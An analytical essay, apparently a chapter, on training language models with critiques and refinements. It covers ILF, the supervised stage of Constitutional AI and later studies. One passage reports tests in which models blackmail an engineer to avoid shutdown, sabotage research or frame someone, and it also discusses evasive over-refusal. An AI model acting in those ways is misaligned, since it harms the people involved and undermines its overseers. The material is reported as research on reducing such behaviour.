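Embedding similarity converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the refinement closest to the critique. In 2022, this raised the win rate over the drafts from 60.5% to 67.0%. The researchers wrote those critiques themselves and often described what the summary should say, so a good refinement resembled the critique. The hired annotators later wrote more varied critiques, and the method did no better than chance on them.

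The two reward models were trained on 5,000 human comparisons of summaries, but neither beat simply choosing the longest refinement, a rule that uses no information about the critique, the post or even the words of the summary. Longer refinements may have been better. Most of the critiques were about missing information, which a longer refinement was more likely to include, and the 48-token limit left little room for padding. But the judges may also have liked longer summaries for their own sake, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

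The result is a reason for caution about every other selector in the table, because a scoring model can beat random choice by favouring longer text, without detecting whether the refinement fixed the fault. Length may also explain part of the rise from 49.6% to 57.4% in main points fixed, since a longer summary has more room for any particular point. Comparing refinements of similar length would test this. A bias towards length matters for training because the final model imitates whatever the selector picks, and on a task without a length limit it could learn to pad its answers.

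Newer models can also be unreliable selectors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of revisions in which only the one written with feedback had fixed the fault. For planted errors, it preferred the fixed version in 54.6% of pairs written by Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% of those written by Qwen3-8B. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. Ties counted as mistakes, so these rates are less bad than they would be if the judge had to pick one of the two. Still, it often missed the repair and tended to favour stylistic changes.

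The judge made these choices without the feedback. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given a description of the right fix and asked whether a revision had made it, its verdicts on planted errors agreed closely with those of human annotators. So a critique can help with choosing a refinement as well as writing it, and ILF uses it this way by including it in the yes-or-no question.

Using one model for both jobs has a further drawback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the successful repair 87.7% of the time for faults it could have fixed unaided, but only 72.2% of the time for faults it would have needed the feedback to fix. A model that can't see the critique therefore chooses less reliably on the faults where the critique helps most.

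## Having the model write the critiques: the supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI uses neither a human critic nor a selection step. In its supervised stage, one model writes the draft, the critique and the revision (Bai and colleagues' term for a refinement), and every revision goes into the training data. People supply 16 written principles, some worked examples and some of the requests. Anthropic wanted the resulting model, SL-CAI, to turn down harmful requests and explain its objections. An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human judgements of harm, often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who rated its answers had rewarded evasiveness.

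### The neighbour's wifi

The procedure starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful, using no data about harm, so it tends to comply with bad requests. It receives a red-team prompt, written to provoke a harmful answer. In Bai and colleagues' example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant's draft answer recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack.

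The program then draws one of the 16 principles at random. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Here the first instruction is to identify ways the model's answer is harmful, unethical, dangerous, illegal and so on. The model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The second instruction is to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In its revision, the model tells the user that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

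The revision then replaces the draft, and the program can repeat the steps with a newly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for each prompt. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so they added worked examples of both to its context.

Another example in the paper starts with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store and goes through four rounds of critique and revision. The first critique correctly notes that the draft gives practical advice on committing a crime, and the first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect, and the second revision hardly changes it. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing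 in the request suggests a child, and the fourth revision leaves the law out.

### What SL-CAI learns to produce

Bai and colleagues fine-tune on the original request paired with each of the four revisions, leaving out the draft, the critiques and the principles.

Some descriptions of the method mention only the last revision as training data. Bai and colleagues do this in their introduction, and Lambert's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* defines the training example as the prompt with the final completion. In their detailed account of the method, however, Bai and colleagues use the revisions from all rounds, which softens the effect of a bad round. In the grocery example, SL-CAI trains on three answers that say theft is against the law and one that doesn't.

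These pairs contain only harmful requests and objections to them. To preserve helpfulness, Bai and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary answers from the helpful assistant, which were not critiqued or revised.

| Training data | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts with revisions | 182,831 | 4 | 731,324 |
| Helpfulness prompts with ordinary answers | 135,296 | 2 | 270,592 |

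About 73% of the training answers are revisions. People wrote all the helpfulness prompts but only 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 from examples. The procedure produced more than 700,000 critiques, none of them written by people.

ILF selects one of several refinements, but Bai and colleagues keep a whole sequence of revisions and describe no check on whether each is better than the last. They also fine-tune a pretrained model with no training as an assistant, instead of the helpful assistant that wrote the drafts. The pretrained model has to learn to be a useful assistant only by imitating the 270,592 ordinary answers.

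### Revising without a critique

When the same model writes the critique and the revision, the critique can only contain what the model could already work out from the request, the draft and the principle. Writing it out might still help, as writing out the steps of a calculation does, but the revision instruction already lists kinds of harm to remove, so the critique has less to add.

Bai and colleagues tested whether critiques improve revisions by having models of different sizes also revise drafts without writing a critique first. They scored both kinds of revision with a 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on human judgements of which answers are less harmful. Revisions that followed a critique generally scored higher for small models, but only slightly higher for large ones.

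The experiment compares only the revisions, and Bai and colleagues do not report an SL-CAI model trained on revisions written without a critique. A tiny difference in score might disappear in training, or it might add up over 731,324 examples. The critique might also matter a great deal on a few prompts, such as those where the harm is hard to notice, without changing the average much.

The preference model's scores are questionable evidence here too. Its training data came from the period when crowdworkers favoured evasive answers, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their preference models learned to reward evasiveness. A critiqued revision could then score higher for being more evasive, although they wanted less evasive answers. Better evidence would come from asking people to compare the two kinds of revision, with instructions to prefer a reasoned objection over a stock refusal.

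Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtle harms. The transparency benefits developers who read the data rather than SL-CAI, which is not trained on the critiques. But the critiques were often unreliable, which makes the transparency argument rather weak. In the grocery example, the model generated a critique calling an answer perfect and then edited the answer, so the critique does not explain the edit.

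### More rounds, more principles

The preference model's harmlessness scores rose with every round, up to the fourth. A second preference model, trained on judgements of helpfulness, gave lower scores as the rounds went on, while a third, trained on both kinds of judgement, gave higher ones. Bai and colleagues warn that preference models become less reliable at high scores. When they read the revisions themselves, they found that the first round nearly always removed most of the harm and that later rounds made only minor improvements. The grocery example fits this pattern, which suggests that much of the critique-writing in later rounds added little.

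Using more principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to produce more varied revisions, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure variety. Many of their 16 principles were also close to restatements of each other, so adding one may not have changed much. *C3AI* (2025) presents a way to select the most informative principles, and its constitution was effective with only 15 of the original 58.

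### SL-CAI against models trained by reinforcement learning

Crowdworkers compared the finished models by talking with two at a time and choosing the better answer to each message. Bai and colleagues turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. SL-CAI was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was more harmless than the assistant trained by RLHF only to be helpful, but less harmless than the one trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. Both RLHF assistants were more helpful than SL-CAI.

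The workers were instructed to prefer a reasoned objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. This probably lowered the score of the assistant trained on harmlessness labels, which was often evasive, but that assistant still beat SL-CAI. So supervised training on revisions improved the model but did not match reinforcement learning with human labels.

Bai and colleagues mainly intended SL-CAI as a starting point for a second stage. In that stage, SL-CAI writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. A preference model trained on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The final model was significantly less harmful than SL-CAI and both RLHF assistants. Lambert notes that Constitutional AI is best known for this second stage, although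 developers now use the ideas behind the first throughout synthetic data generation and filtering.

### Critiques from small open models

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique and revision steps on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them on the results. They first removed one direction from the models' internal activations to suppress refusals, so that the drafts would contain harmful content to correct. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

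The two Llama-based models became much less harmful after revision, especially the one trained to reason before answering. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved less because their critiques often missed the harm, and some suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but kept the harmful content and added a warning.

These results make model-written critiques look more important than Anthropic's experiment did, since a critique that praises or improves a harmful draft can misdirect the revision. However, Chacón Menke and Tan did not test revision without a critique, so Gemma and Qwen might have done just as badly that way.

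Suppressing refusals may also have made the models worse critics. Qwen's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, because it almost always answered that nothing was wrong. Yet it could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that the models retained knowledge about harm but did not reliably apply it in open-ended critiques, and that better prompts might help. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary Qwen or Gemma model would be a poor critic.

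### The Llama model that could not stop saying goodbye

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, ran both stages on Llama 3 8B. Zhang first taught the pretrained model to follow instructions, then had it criticise and revise its answers to red-team prompts from Anthropic. The supervised stage used 10,000 prompts, each paired with its final revision. For the second stage, GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Zhang trained the model on those choices with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

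| Measure | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT Bench, first question | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT Bench, follow-up question | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The model became safer but somewhat less helpful, as Bai and colleagues' revisions had. Most of the drop in helpfulness was on follow-up questions, possibly because the revision data paired a single question with a single answer, and Zhang does not mention adding ordinary helpful answers to it. Zhang tested only the model that had gone through both stages, so the table doesn't show the effect of the supervised stage alone.

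Some of the final model's answers also ended in a loop, repeatedly inviting further questions and wishing the user a great day with a smiley. Zhang calls this model collapse and traces it to the supervised stage, where many of the revisions contained repeated emojis. Zhang's explanation is that the model learned to repeat emojis and then extended this to whole sentences.

That diagnosis is plausible, but the 2025 paper does not test it by training on revisions without the emojis. Nor does the paper establish Zhang's suggestion that small models can't improve themselves, because Anthropic's larger model also differed in its training data and reinforcement learning method. "Collapse" may also be too broad a word. It usually refers to models that lose variety and accumulate errors as they train repeatedly on their own outputs, and Lambert associates the problem mostly with unfiltered, repetitive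 text from a single model. Zhang's data fits that description, but the model may have copied a visible fault after one cycle simply because supervised fine-tuning trained it to.

In a later Stanford course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, looping sentences and cut-off endings from the revisions. Zhang instructed it to preserve the meaning and never to turn a refusal into compliance or compliance into a refusal. GPT-4o-mini later cleaned the pairs of answers used in DPO in the same way, in case the fine-tuned model had started repeating itself again.

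Training then ran smoothly. The loss in the supervised stage fell from 2.06 to 1.73, and in the second stage the share of pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer rose from 32% to 68%. Zhang takes this as evidence that cleaning prevented the collapse, but a model whose training loss falls smoothly can still loop when it writes freely. Zhang wrote programs to measure repetition, safety and helpfulness on new prompts but did not run them for the project, and did not do a matching run on uncleaned data. The cleaning is sensible and takes little effort, but its effect on the loops is still unknown.

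### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

Anthropic has used Constitutional AI to train its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026, it replaced its list of separate principles with a long constitution that explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it describes. Anthropic hoped that learning the reasons would help models handle unfamiliar situations better. Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data: documents about the constitution, conversations in which it is relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. The answers and rankings correspond roughly to the two stages of the 2022 method.

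*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic makes some of this data. For the documents, Claude first lists about a hundred types of text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafts documents of each subtype. Another instance of Claude compares each draft with the constitution, lists the problems and writes an improved version. This is the 2022 critique and revision method, but with the whole constitution in place of one randomly chosen principle. A further step scores the documents and filters out bad ones, a quality check that SL-CAI lacked.

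Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect on agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions a model takes while pursuing a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that documents about a model's intended values change what it learns from later fine-tuning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, the model tested scored much the same in realistic chat and agent tests whether it was trained on documents about aligned AI or about misaligned AI.

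A smaller dataset provides more direct evidence about revision. In it, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve a reasonable goal. Claude writes the prompt, reviews and rewrites it, then answers it with a relevant section of the constitution in its context. A new instance of Claude reads the prompt, the answer and that section, and rewrites the answer to follow the section more closely. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on versions of this dataset and averaged its misalignment rate over three tests, which gave it opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

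| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Full procedure | about 1% |
| Without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answers | 19% |

The training barely helped without the last rewrite. Sonnet 4 wrote its own training data, so it learned something from its revisions that it did not learn from its first answers, even though it was given part of the constitution both times. This is stronger evidence for revision than anything in the 2022 paper, which scored the revisions instead of comparing trained models.

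It provides less evidence about critiques, because Kutasov and colleagues removed the whole rewriting step, including Claude's review of the first answer, and did not test a rewrite with no review. The rewritten answers may have differed in length or style as well as in how closely they followed the constitution. Separating these effects would require three datasets built from the same first answers: one with the answers unchanged, one with direct rewrites, and one with rewrites that follow a written critique.

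## Fine-tuning on the refinements alone

The last step of ILF is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the refinement the selector chose. Scheurer et al. and Chen et al. derive this step from a more ambitious goal, and the derivation shows what must be true for it to be right to train on one refinement per prompt.

### From an ideal model to a single refinement

Take one prompt $c$, such as a Reddit post to summarise, and let the reward $R(x, c)$ measure how good an output $x$ is. The derivation starts from an ideal model that writes better outputs more often:

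$$p^*_c(x) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(x, c))}{Z_c}$$

The constant $Z_c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the ideal model favours good outputs. If $\beta$ is 0, all outputs are equally likely, and if it is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the best one.

Training should bring the real model, $\pi_\theta$, close to the ideal one, as measured by the KL divergence:

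$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*_c, \pi_\theta) = \sum_x p^*_c(x) \log p^*_c(x) - \sum_x p^*_c(x) \log \pi_\theta(x \mid c)$$

Only the second sum depends on the model's parameters, so minimising the KL divergence is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss on text written by the ideal model.

Nobody can sample from the ideal model, and the sum runs over every possible text. Importance sampling gets around both problems by drawing outputs from an easier distribution, $q_c$, and weighting each one to correct for how often $q_c$ produces it:

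$$L_c(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_c}\left[\frac{p^*_c(x)}{q_c(x)} \log \pi_\theta(x \mid c)\right]$$

In ILF, $q_c$ is the whole process of drafting, critiquing and refining. The model writes a draft $x_0$, a critic writes a critique $f$, and the refinement model $\pi_\psi$ writes a refinement $x_1$:

$$q_c(x_1) = \sum_{x_0, f} \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\; p(f \mid c, x_0)\; \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid c, x_0, f)$$

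In the derivation, a good critique helps only by making high-reward outputs more common in $q_c$, so a handful of samples is more likely to include one.

The weights require the value of $q_c(x_1)$, which nobody can compute because it sums over every critique a person might have written. Scheurer and colleagues assume that it is the same for every sampled refinement. The weights then depend only on the rewards, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives:

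$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}$$

Finally, they let $\beta$ go to infinity. All the weight moves to the refinement with the highest reward, $x^*$, and the loss for the prompt becomes:

$$L_c(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(x^* \mid c)$$

### Three refinements with made-up rewards

Suppose the refinement model writes three summaries of a post, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Their weights in the loss are:

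| Refinement | Reward | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 41.2% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| B | 0.7 | 33.8% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| C | 0.4 | 25.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With a β of 1, the model learns from all three summaries, including the poor one, but with a β of 50 it learns only from A.

The assumption about $q_c$ looks like the weakest part of the derivation. Scheurer and colleagues justify it by saying that high-quality feedback makes all the samples equally good, but equally good samples can have different probabilities. If the refinements were equally good, there would also be no reason to select among them. If the process writes B three times as often as A, and C six times as often as A, the correct weights with a β of 1 would be 72.8%, 19.9% and 7.4%, far from those in the table. With a β of 50, A still gets almost all the weight, because the differences in reward outweigh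 any moderate difference in probability. The last step of the derivation therefore makes the assumption almost harmless for summaries.

For programs, the assumption does matter. The reward is 1 if a program passes the unit tests and 0 if it fails, so the ideal model would write every correct program equally often. Chen and colleagues train on one passing repair chosen at random, which favours the repairs that the refinement model writes most often. This is probably an improvement, since the ideal model would write a correct program of a thousand lines as often as one of three lines.

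The choice of reward is a more serious problem. The derivation needs a measure of the summary's quality, but Scheurer and colleagues use a model's estimate of whether the summary followed the critique. A summary can follow the critique by adding a missing fact and still lose a more important one. With an infinite β, the loss puts all the weight on the selector's first choice, even though judges preferred that choice to a random refinement only 56% of the time.

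With an infinite β, the ideal model writes only the best output. This also undermines an advantage that Scheurer and colleagues claim for ILF, that it learns a varied set of good outputs whereas reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest reward. Any remaining variety comes from the small number of samples, because the best of five refinements is usually not the best possible summary. By the standard formula for best-of-N, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, choosing the best of five shifts the distribution of refinements by a KL divergence of only 0.81 nats (units based on natural logarithms), compared with 3.17 for the best of 64.

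### The Bayesian reading

In a second derivation, Scheurer and colleagues treat ILF as Bayesian inference. ILF here aims to raise the probability that the model's output is good, using expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The E-step builds a distribution that favours good outputs, which ILF does by drafting, critiquing, refining and selecting. The M-step fits the model to samples from that distribution, which again means fine-tuning on the chosen refinements. RLHF with a penalty on KL divergence has a similar Bayesian form.

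EM guarantees that a round does no harm only if both steps are done properly. An exact E-step would reweight the model's own outputs by quality, without a critique. ILF instead uses a critic and a refinement model, based on an informal argument that the drafts are already reasonable, the critique is informative, and the selector prefers improvements. The derivation also assumes that the model being trained writes both the drafts and the refinements. In the summarisation experiment, InstructGPT wrote both, but the team trained the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune that InstructGPT model.

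### What happens to the critique

The model's parameters change according to the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta L_c = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x^* \mid c)$$

The draft and the critique do not appear in the training objective. If a careful critique and the comment "Great job!" lead to the same refinement, they produce the same update. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, a journal paper that merges the two ILF projects, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the objective is supervised learning on the best refinements and that feedback only makes those refinements easier to obtain.

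Fine-tuning on the refinements alone can lose explanations that were in the feedback. In one task from the code dataset, the program had to count the lists inside a tuple, and it failed when there was only one list. The critic explained that Python then goes one level down and looks at the list's elements, and suggested checking for this case and wrapping the single list in another one. A repaired program would contain the check but not the explanation of how Python treats a single list, which is the part that applies to other programs. A model might work out the general rule from many such repairs, but no part of the loss specifically rewards this.

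The critique can therefore affect the model only by changing which refinement goes into the training data or whether a prompt has a usable refinement. The trained model can't contain more information about the critiques than the prompts and refinements do.

In the summarisation experiments, the full loss has one more term, for the prompt:

$$L_c(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(x^* \mid c) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(c)$$

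Besides predicting the summary, the model learns to predict the Reddit post, through a loss term with a small weight $\lambda$. Scheurer and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 0.1 and settled on 0 for 100 examples, 0.05 for 1,000 and 0.1 for 5,000. Even at 0.1, a 300-token post contributes as much to the loss as its 30-token summary if the loss per token is the same. The critique isn't part of this term either.

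The researchers tuned these settings on human-written summaries and reused them for the other datasets, so any advantage from tuning would have gone to the models trained on human summaries. They mistakenly trained the 1,000-example models for refinements and drafts with a weight of 0 instead of 0.05. This probably made little difference, since the two weights gave almost the same perplexity in tuning (6.71 and 6.68).

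### Refinements against human summaries

For the main test, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 on refinements, human summaries or drafts of the same 5,000 posts. Each model then summarised 698 new posts, and people ranked the results together with a human summary. Judges preferred the project's human summaries to the Reddit authors' own 72% of the time, so they are a demanding reference. The researchers later ran a second evaluation with some of the same model summaries and some new competitors. The table gives win rates over the human summaries, with standard errors.

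| Model | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% ± 1.7 | 36.0% ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% ± 1.7 | 35.4% ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on drafts | 27.3% ± 1.7 | not included |
| InstructGPT, which wrote the drafts | 22.5% ± 1.6 | not included |

The 5,000-example results don't support Scheurer and colleagues' conclusion that ILF outperforms fine-tuning on human summaries. The gap in win rate is 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 points in the second, with standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.5 if the two models' win rates are independent. The errors are probably correlated, because both models summarised the same posts and were compared with the same human summaries, and this would make the standard errors somewhat smaller. But even with a correlation of 0.5, the larger gap is only 1.4 standard errors.

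The repeat also shows how noisy the judgements are. The ILF summaries were identical in both evaluations, yet their win rate rose by 4.7 points, about twice the largest gap between ILF and human text. ILF came out ahead with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, which is weak evidence of a real advantage. A safer conclusion is that the two kinds of training data worked about equally well. If so, there is little practical reason to prefer ILF on this task, because a critique took almost as long to write as a summary.

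A tie is still surprising, because judges had rated the human summaries well above the selected refinements.

ILF leads InstructGPT by 8.8 points, which is far beyond chance, but the model trained on InstructGPT's unimproved drafts already leads it by 4.8 points. More than half of ILF's apparent gain therefore came without any critique or refinement. The refinements account for the remaining 4.0 points, which is about 1.7 standard errors. One possible reason for the gain from drafts alone is the length limit. The researchers cut summaries off at 48 tokens and deleted unfinished sentences at the end, so a model trained on the trimmed drafts could learn to finish in time.

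With only 100 examples, fine-tuning on refinements and fine-tuning on drafts both gave a win rate of 19.6%, below InstructGPT's. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on 100 refinements beat both InstructGPT and fine-tuning on drafts. That evaluation used only 100 posts, and the researchers judged the summaries themselves, so the later result is more reliable.

### Adding a reward model

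The second evaluation also included best-of-64, where a model writes 64 summaries of a post and the OPT reward model picks one. With InstructGPT writing the summaries, best-of-64 reached a win rate of 45.1%, compared with 36.0% for ILF. The human comparisons used to train the reward model took about a third as long as the critiques. But best-of-64 requires 64 summaries for each post, while the ILF model writes one.

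Using the ILF model to write the 64 summaries raised the win rate to 50.8%, level with human summaries. Scheurer and colleagues take this as a sign that critiques and comparisons carry different information about what people want. The increase of 5.7 points is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but it may have little to do with critiques. Switching from InstructGPT to GPT-3 trained on drafts had already raised the win rate by 4.8 points without best-of-64. The researchers could credit the critiques only if they had also run best-of-64 on the models trained on drafts and those trained on human summaries.

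### Seventy-eight programs

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono on correct programs for 78 tasks that it had failed 30 times. They compared repairs from their refinement model with the annotators' repairs and with the dataset's reference solutions. The 2024 paper adds two versions in which OpenAI models wrote the repairs, guided by human critiques and two worked examples.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
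|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements by trained CodeGen-Mono (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Refinements by GPT-3.5 | 34% | 68% |
| Refinements by GPT-4 | 32% | 65% |

ILF scored 36%, 10 points higher than the model before fine-tuning. The 2024 abstract reports an improvement from 22% to 36%, but 22% is the score after fine-tuning on reference solutions, which made the model slightly worse.

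The test set has only 100 tasks, and the papers give no standard errors. The standard error of each pass@1 could be as large as 5 points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. ILF's 3-point lead over human repairs is well within the noise, as are the differences among the three refinement models. Its 14-point lead over reference solutions is harder to attribute to noise. ILF was also at a slight disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for the other datasets but gave ILF the settings that worked best for reference solutions.

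ILF had an advantage over human repairs because its refinement model had already been trained on 44 repairs from other tasks. The versions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly matched human repairs without those 44 examples.

The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also suggest why InstructGPT's critiques and repairs had made such poor training data. InstructGPT's poor critiques are a more likely cause than CodeGen-Mono learning badly from another model's repairs. The results aren't conclusive, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also better programmers than InstructGPT.

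Fine-tuning on human repairs led to a pass@1 score 11 points higher than fine-tuning on reference solutions, which may be the most informative comparison in the table. People wrote both sets, and both are correct and cover the same tasks. The main difference is that each repair is a small edit of CodeGen-Mono's own faulty program, which an annotator could have made without writing a critique.

### Are refinements easier to learn?

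Both teams suggest that refinements work well because they are close to what the model would write anyway. They measure closeness with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had these losses on 1,000 summaries of each kind:

| Text | Loss per token | Perplexity | Win rate after training on it |
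|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1.19 | 3.3 | 27.3% |
| Refinements | 1.37 | 3.9 | 31.3% |
| Human summaries | 1.61 | 5.0 | 28.9% |

Neither closeness nor quality alone can explain the last column, since the drafts were closest but gave the worst model, and the human summaries were best but didn't give the best model. A mixture of the two would fit, with refinements good enough to teach the model something and familiar enough for it to learn from. But the three win rates barely differ statistically, so many other explanations would fit too.

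Scheurer and colleagues add that the model trained on refinements predicts new refinements better than the model trained on human summaries predicts new human summaries. The refinements are therefore more predictable, as one would expect, since a single model wrote all of them and 31 people wrote the summaries. This does not show that a model learns to summarise better from predictable text.

For programs, Chen and colleagues found similar perplexities for all three kinds of training data, except that the reference solutions included more programs with a perplexity of 100 or higher. They suggest that these unusual programs made the reference solutions harder to learn from. The same pattern also fits another explanation they mention, that repairs target the mistakes CodeGen-Mono actually makes. Training again without the high-perplexity reference solutions could separate the two explanations.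 If the score rose to about 33%, the unusual programs would be enough to explain the gap.

The summarisation team also expected training on familiar text to change the model less, and measured the KL divergence between GPT-3 and each fine-tuned model. A higher divergence means a larger change.

| Training data | KL from fine-tuned model to GPT-3 | KL from GPT-3 to fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
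| Drafts | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.11 |
| Refinements | 1.10 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| Human summaries | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |

Training on refinements changed the model most, which surprised Scheurer and colleagues. Their main text says human summaries came second, but their appendix figures show them last. The least familiar text therefore changed the model least, according to those figures. This is hard to reconcile with the closeness explanation and with Chen and colleagues' claim that training on refinements requires smaller adjustments to the weights.

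However, the measurement has little to do with summarising, because the researchers sampled 2,000 texts of 64 tokens from each model using an empty prompt instead of a post. Training can change a model's summaries and its unprompted text by very different amounts. A better test would sample summaries of real posts from the fine-tuned models and compute the probabilities of those summaries under GPT-3.

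### Later evidence on a model's own text

More recent work supports part of the closeness explanation, mainly the idea that unfamiliar text makes a model forget what it already knew. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) compares training models that handle both images and text on their own reasoning, produced through reinforcement learning, with training them on reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model's own reasoning had much lower perplexity under the original model. Training on GPT-4o's reasoning steadily raised the perplexity of sentences that expressed the model's earlier knowledge, while training on the model's own reasoning kept it low. This result is clearer than those from the ILF papers, but it concerns forgetting, and the experiment involved no critique.

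Results on the target task are more mixed. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) uses perplexity to choose among ways of producing training answers, including basing them on human-written examples and having a model reword reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 45.0% when trained on the reworded answers and 50.4% when trained on the answers based on human examples. Another model scored 81.3% and 80.9%, respectively. Having a model reword a correct answer therefore doesn't reliably make it better training data.

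*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) applies the idea to individual tokens, training mainly on those to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. A similar experiment on the code data could mask the unlikely tokens in the reference solutions. This would make the training targets more likely under the model without changing who wrote the programs or which bugs they address.

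Fine-tuning a model on text similar to its own writing is not enough if the text contains nothing new. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, the first answers and the rewritten ones were presumably both close to Claude Sonnet 4's usual writing, but only fine-tuning on the rewritten ones reduced misalignment much. No one compared these answers with ones written by people or by another model.

Some newer methods keep the training data close to the model by design. The method in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), like Song and colleagues' method, trains a model on its own second attempts, written after a judge has commented on the first. The same model therefore writes the refinements and learns from them, as in the EM derivation but not in the GPT-3 experiment.

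### The missing control

Neither ILF team fine-tuned a model on refinements written without a critique. Scheurer and colleagues produced such refinements for the validation posts but not the training posts. Their experiments therefore compare training on refinements with training on drafts and human summaries, but can't show how much of the benefit depends on the critiques.

A rough calculation suggests that the critique's effect on the final model would have been hard to detect. The selected refinements beat the drafts by 19.1 points more than an even split, and training on them improved the final model by 4.0 points compared with training on drafts. If the improvement is proportional to the refinements' margin over an even split, training on refinements made without a critique or selection, whose margin was 9.4 points, would add about 2.0 points. Selecting the best of five might raise that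 to about 3.1, which leaves 1 to 2 points for the critique. The proportional rule is crude, and it fails for human summaries, which did far worse than it predicts. But if the true difference were 2 points, detecting it at two standard errors would take about 4,000 test posts instead of 698.

For programs, the control would mean training the refinement model on the same 44 repairs and then having it repair the other tasks, both without critiques. The unit tests would still remove every wrong program, so the critiques would mainly affect how many tasks were repaired. If the model repaired 50 tasks without critiques and 78 with them, the critiques would have contributed 28 training examples, probably on the harder tasks. Another control could also drop the drafts and have GPT-4 solve each task from its description. If training on those solutions also brought CodeGen-Mono to around 32%, the critiques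 and drafts would have added nothing that a stronger model couldn't supply.

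## Adding the critique to the training loss

ILF keeps the critique out of the loss. A developer can instead train the model to read the prompt $c$ and the draft $x_0$, then write the critique $f$ followed by the refinement $x_1$. In the 2023 summarisation project, critiques averaged about 20 tokens and summaries could have up to 48. With those lengths, the loss is:

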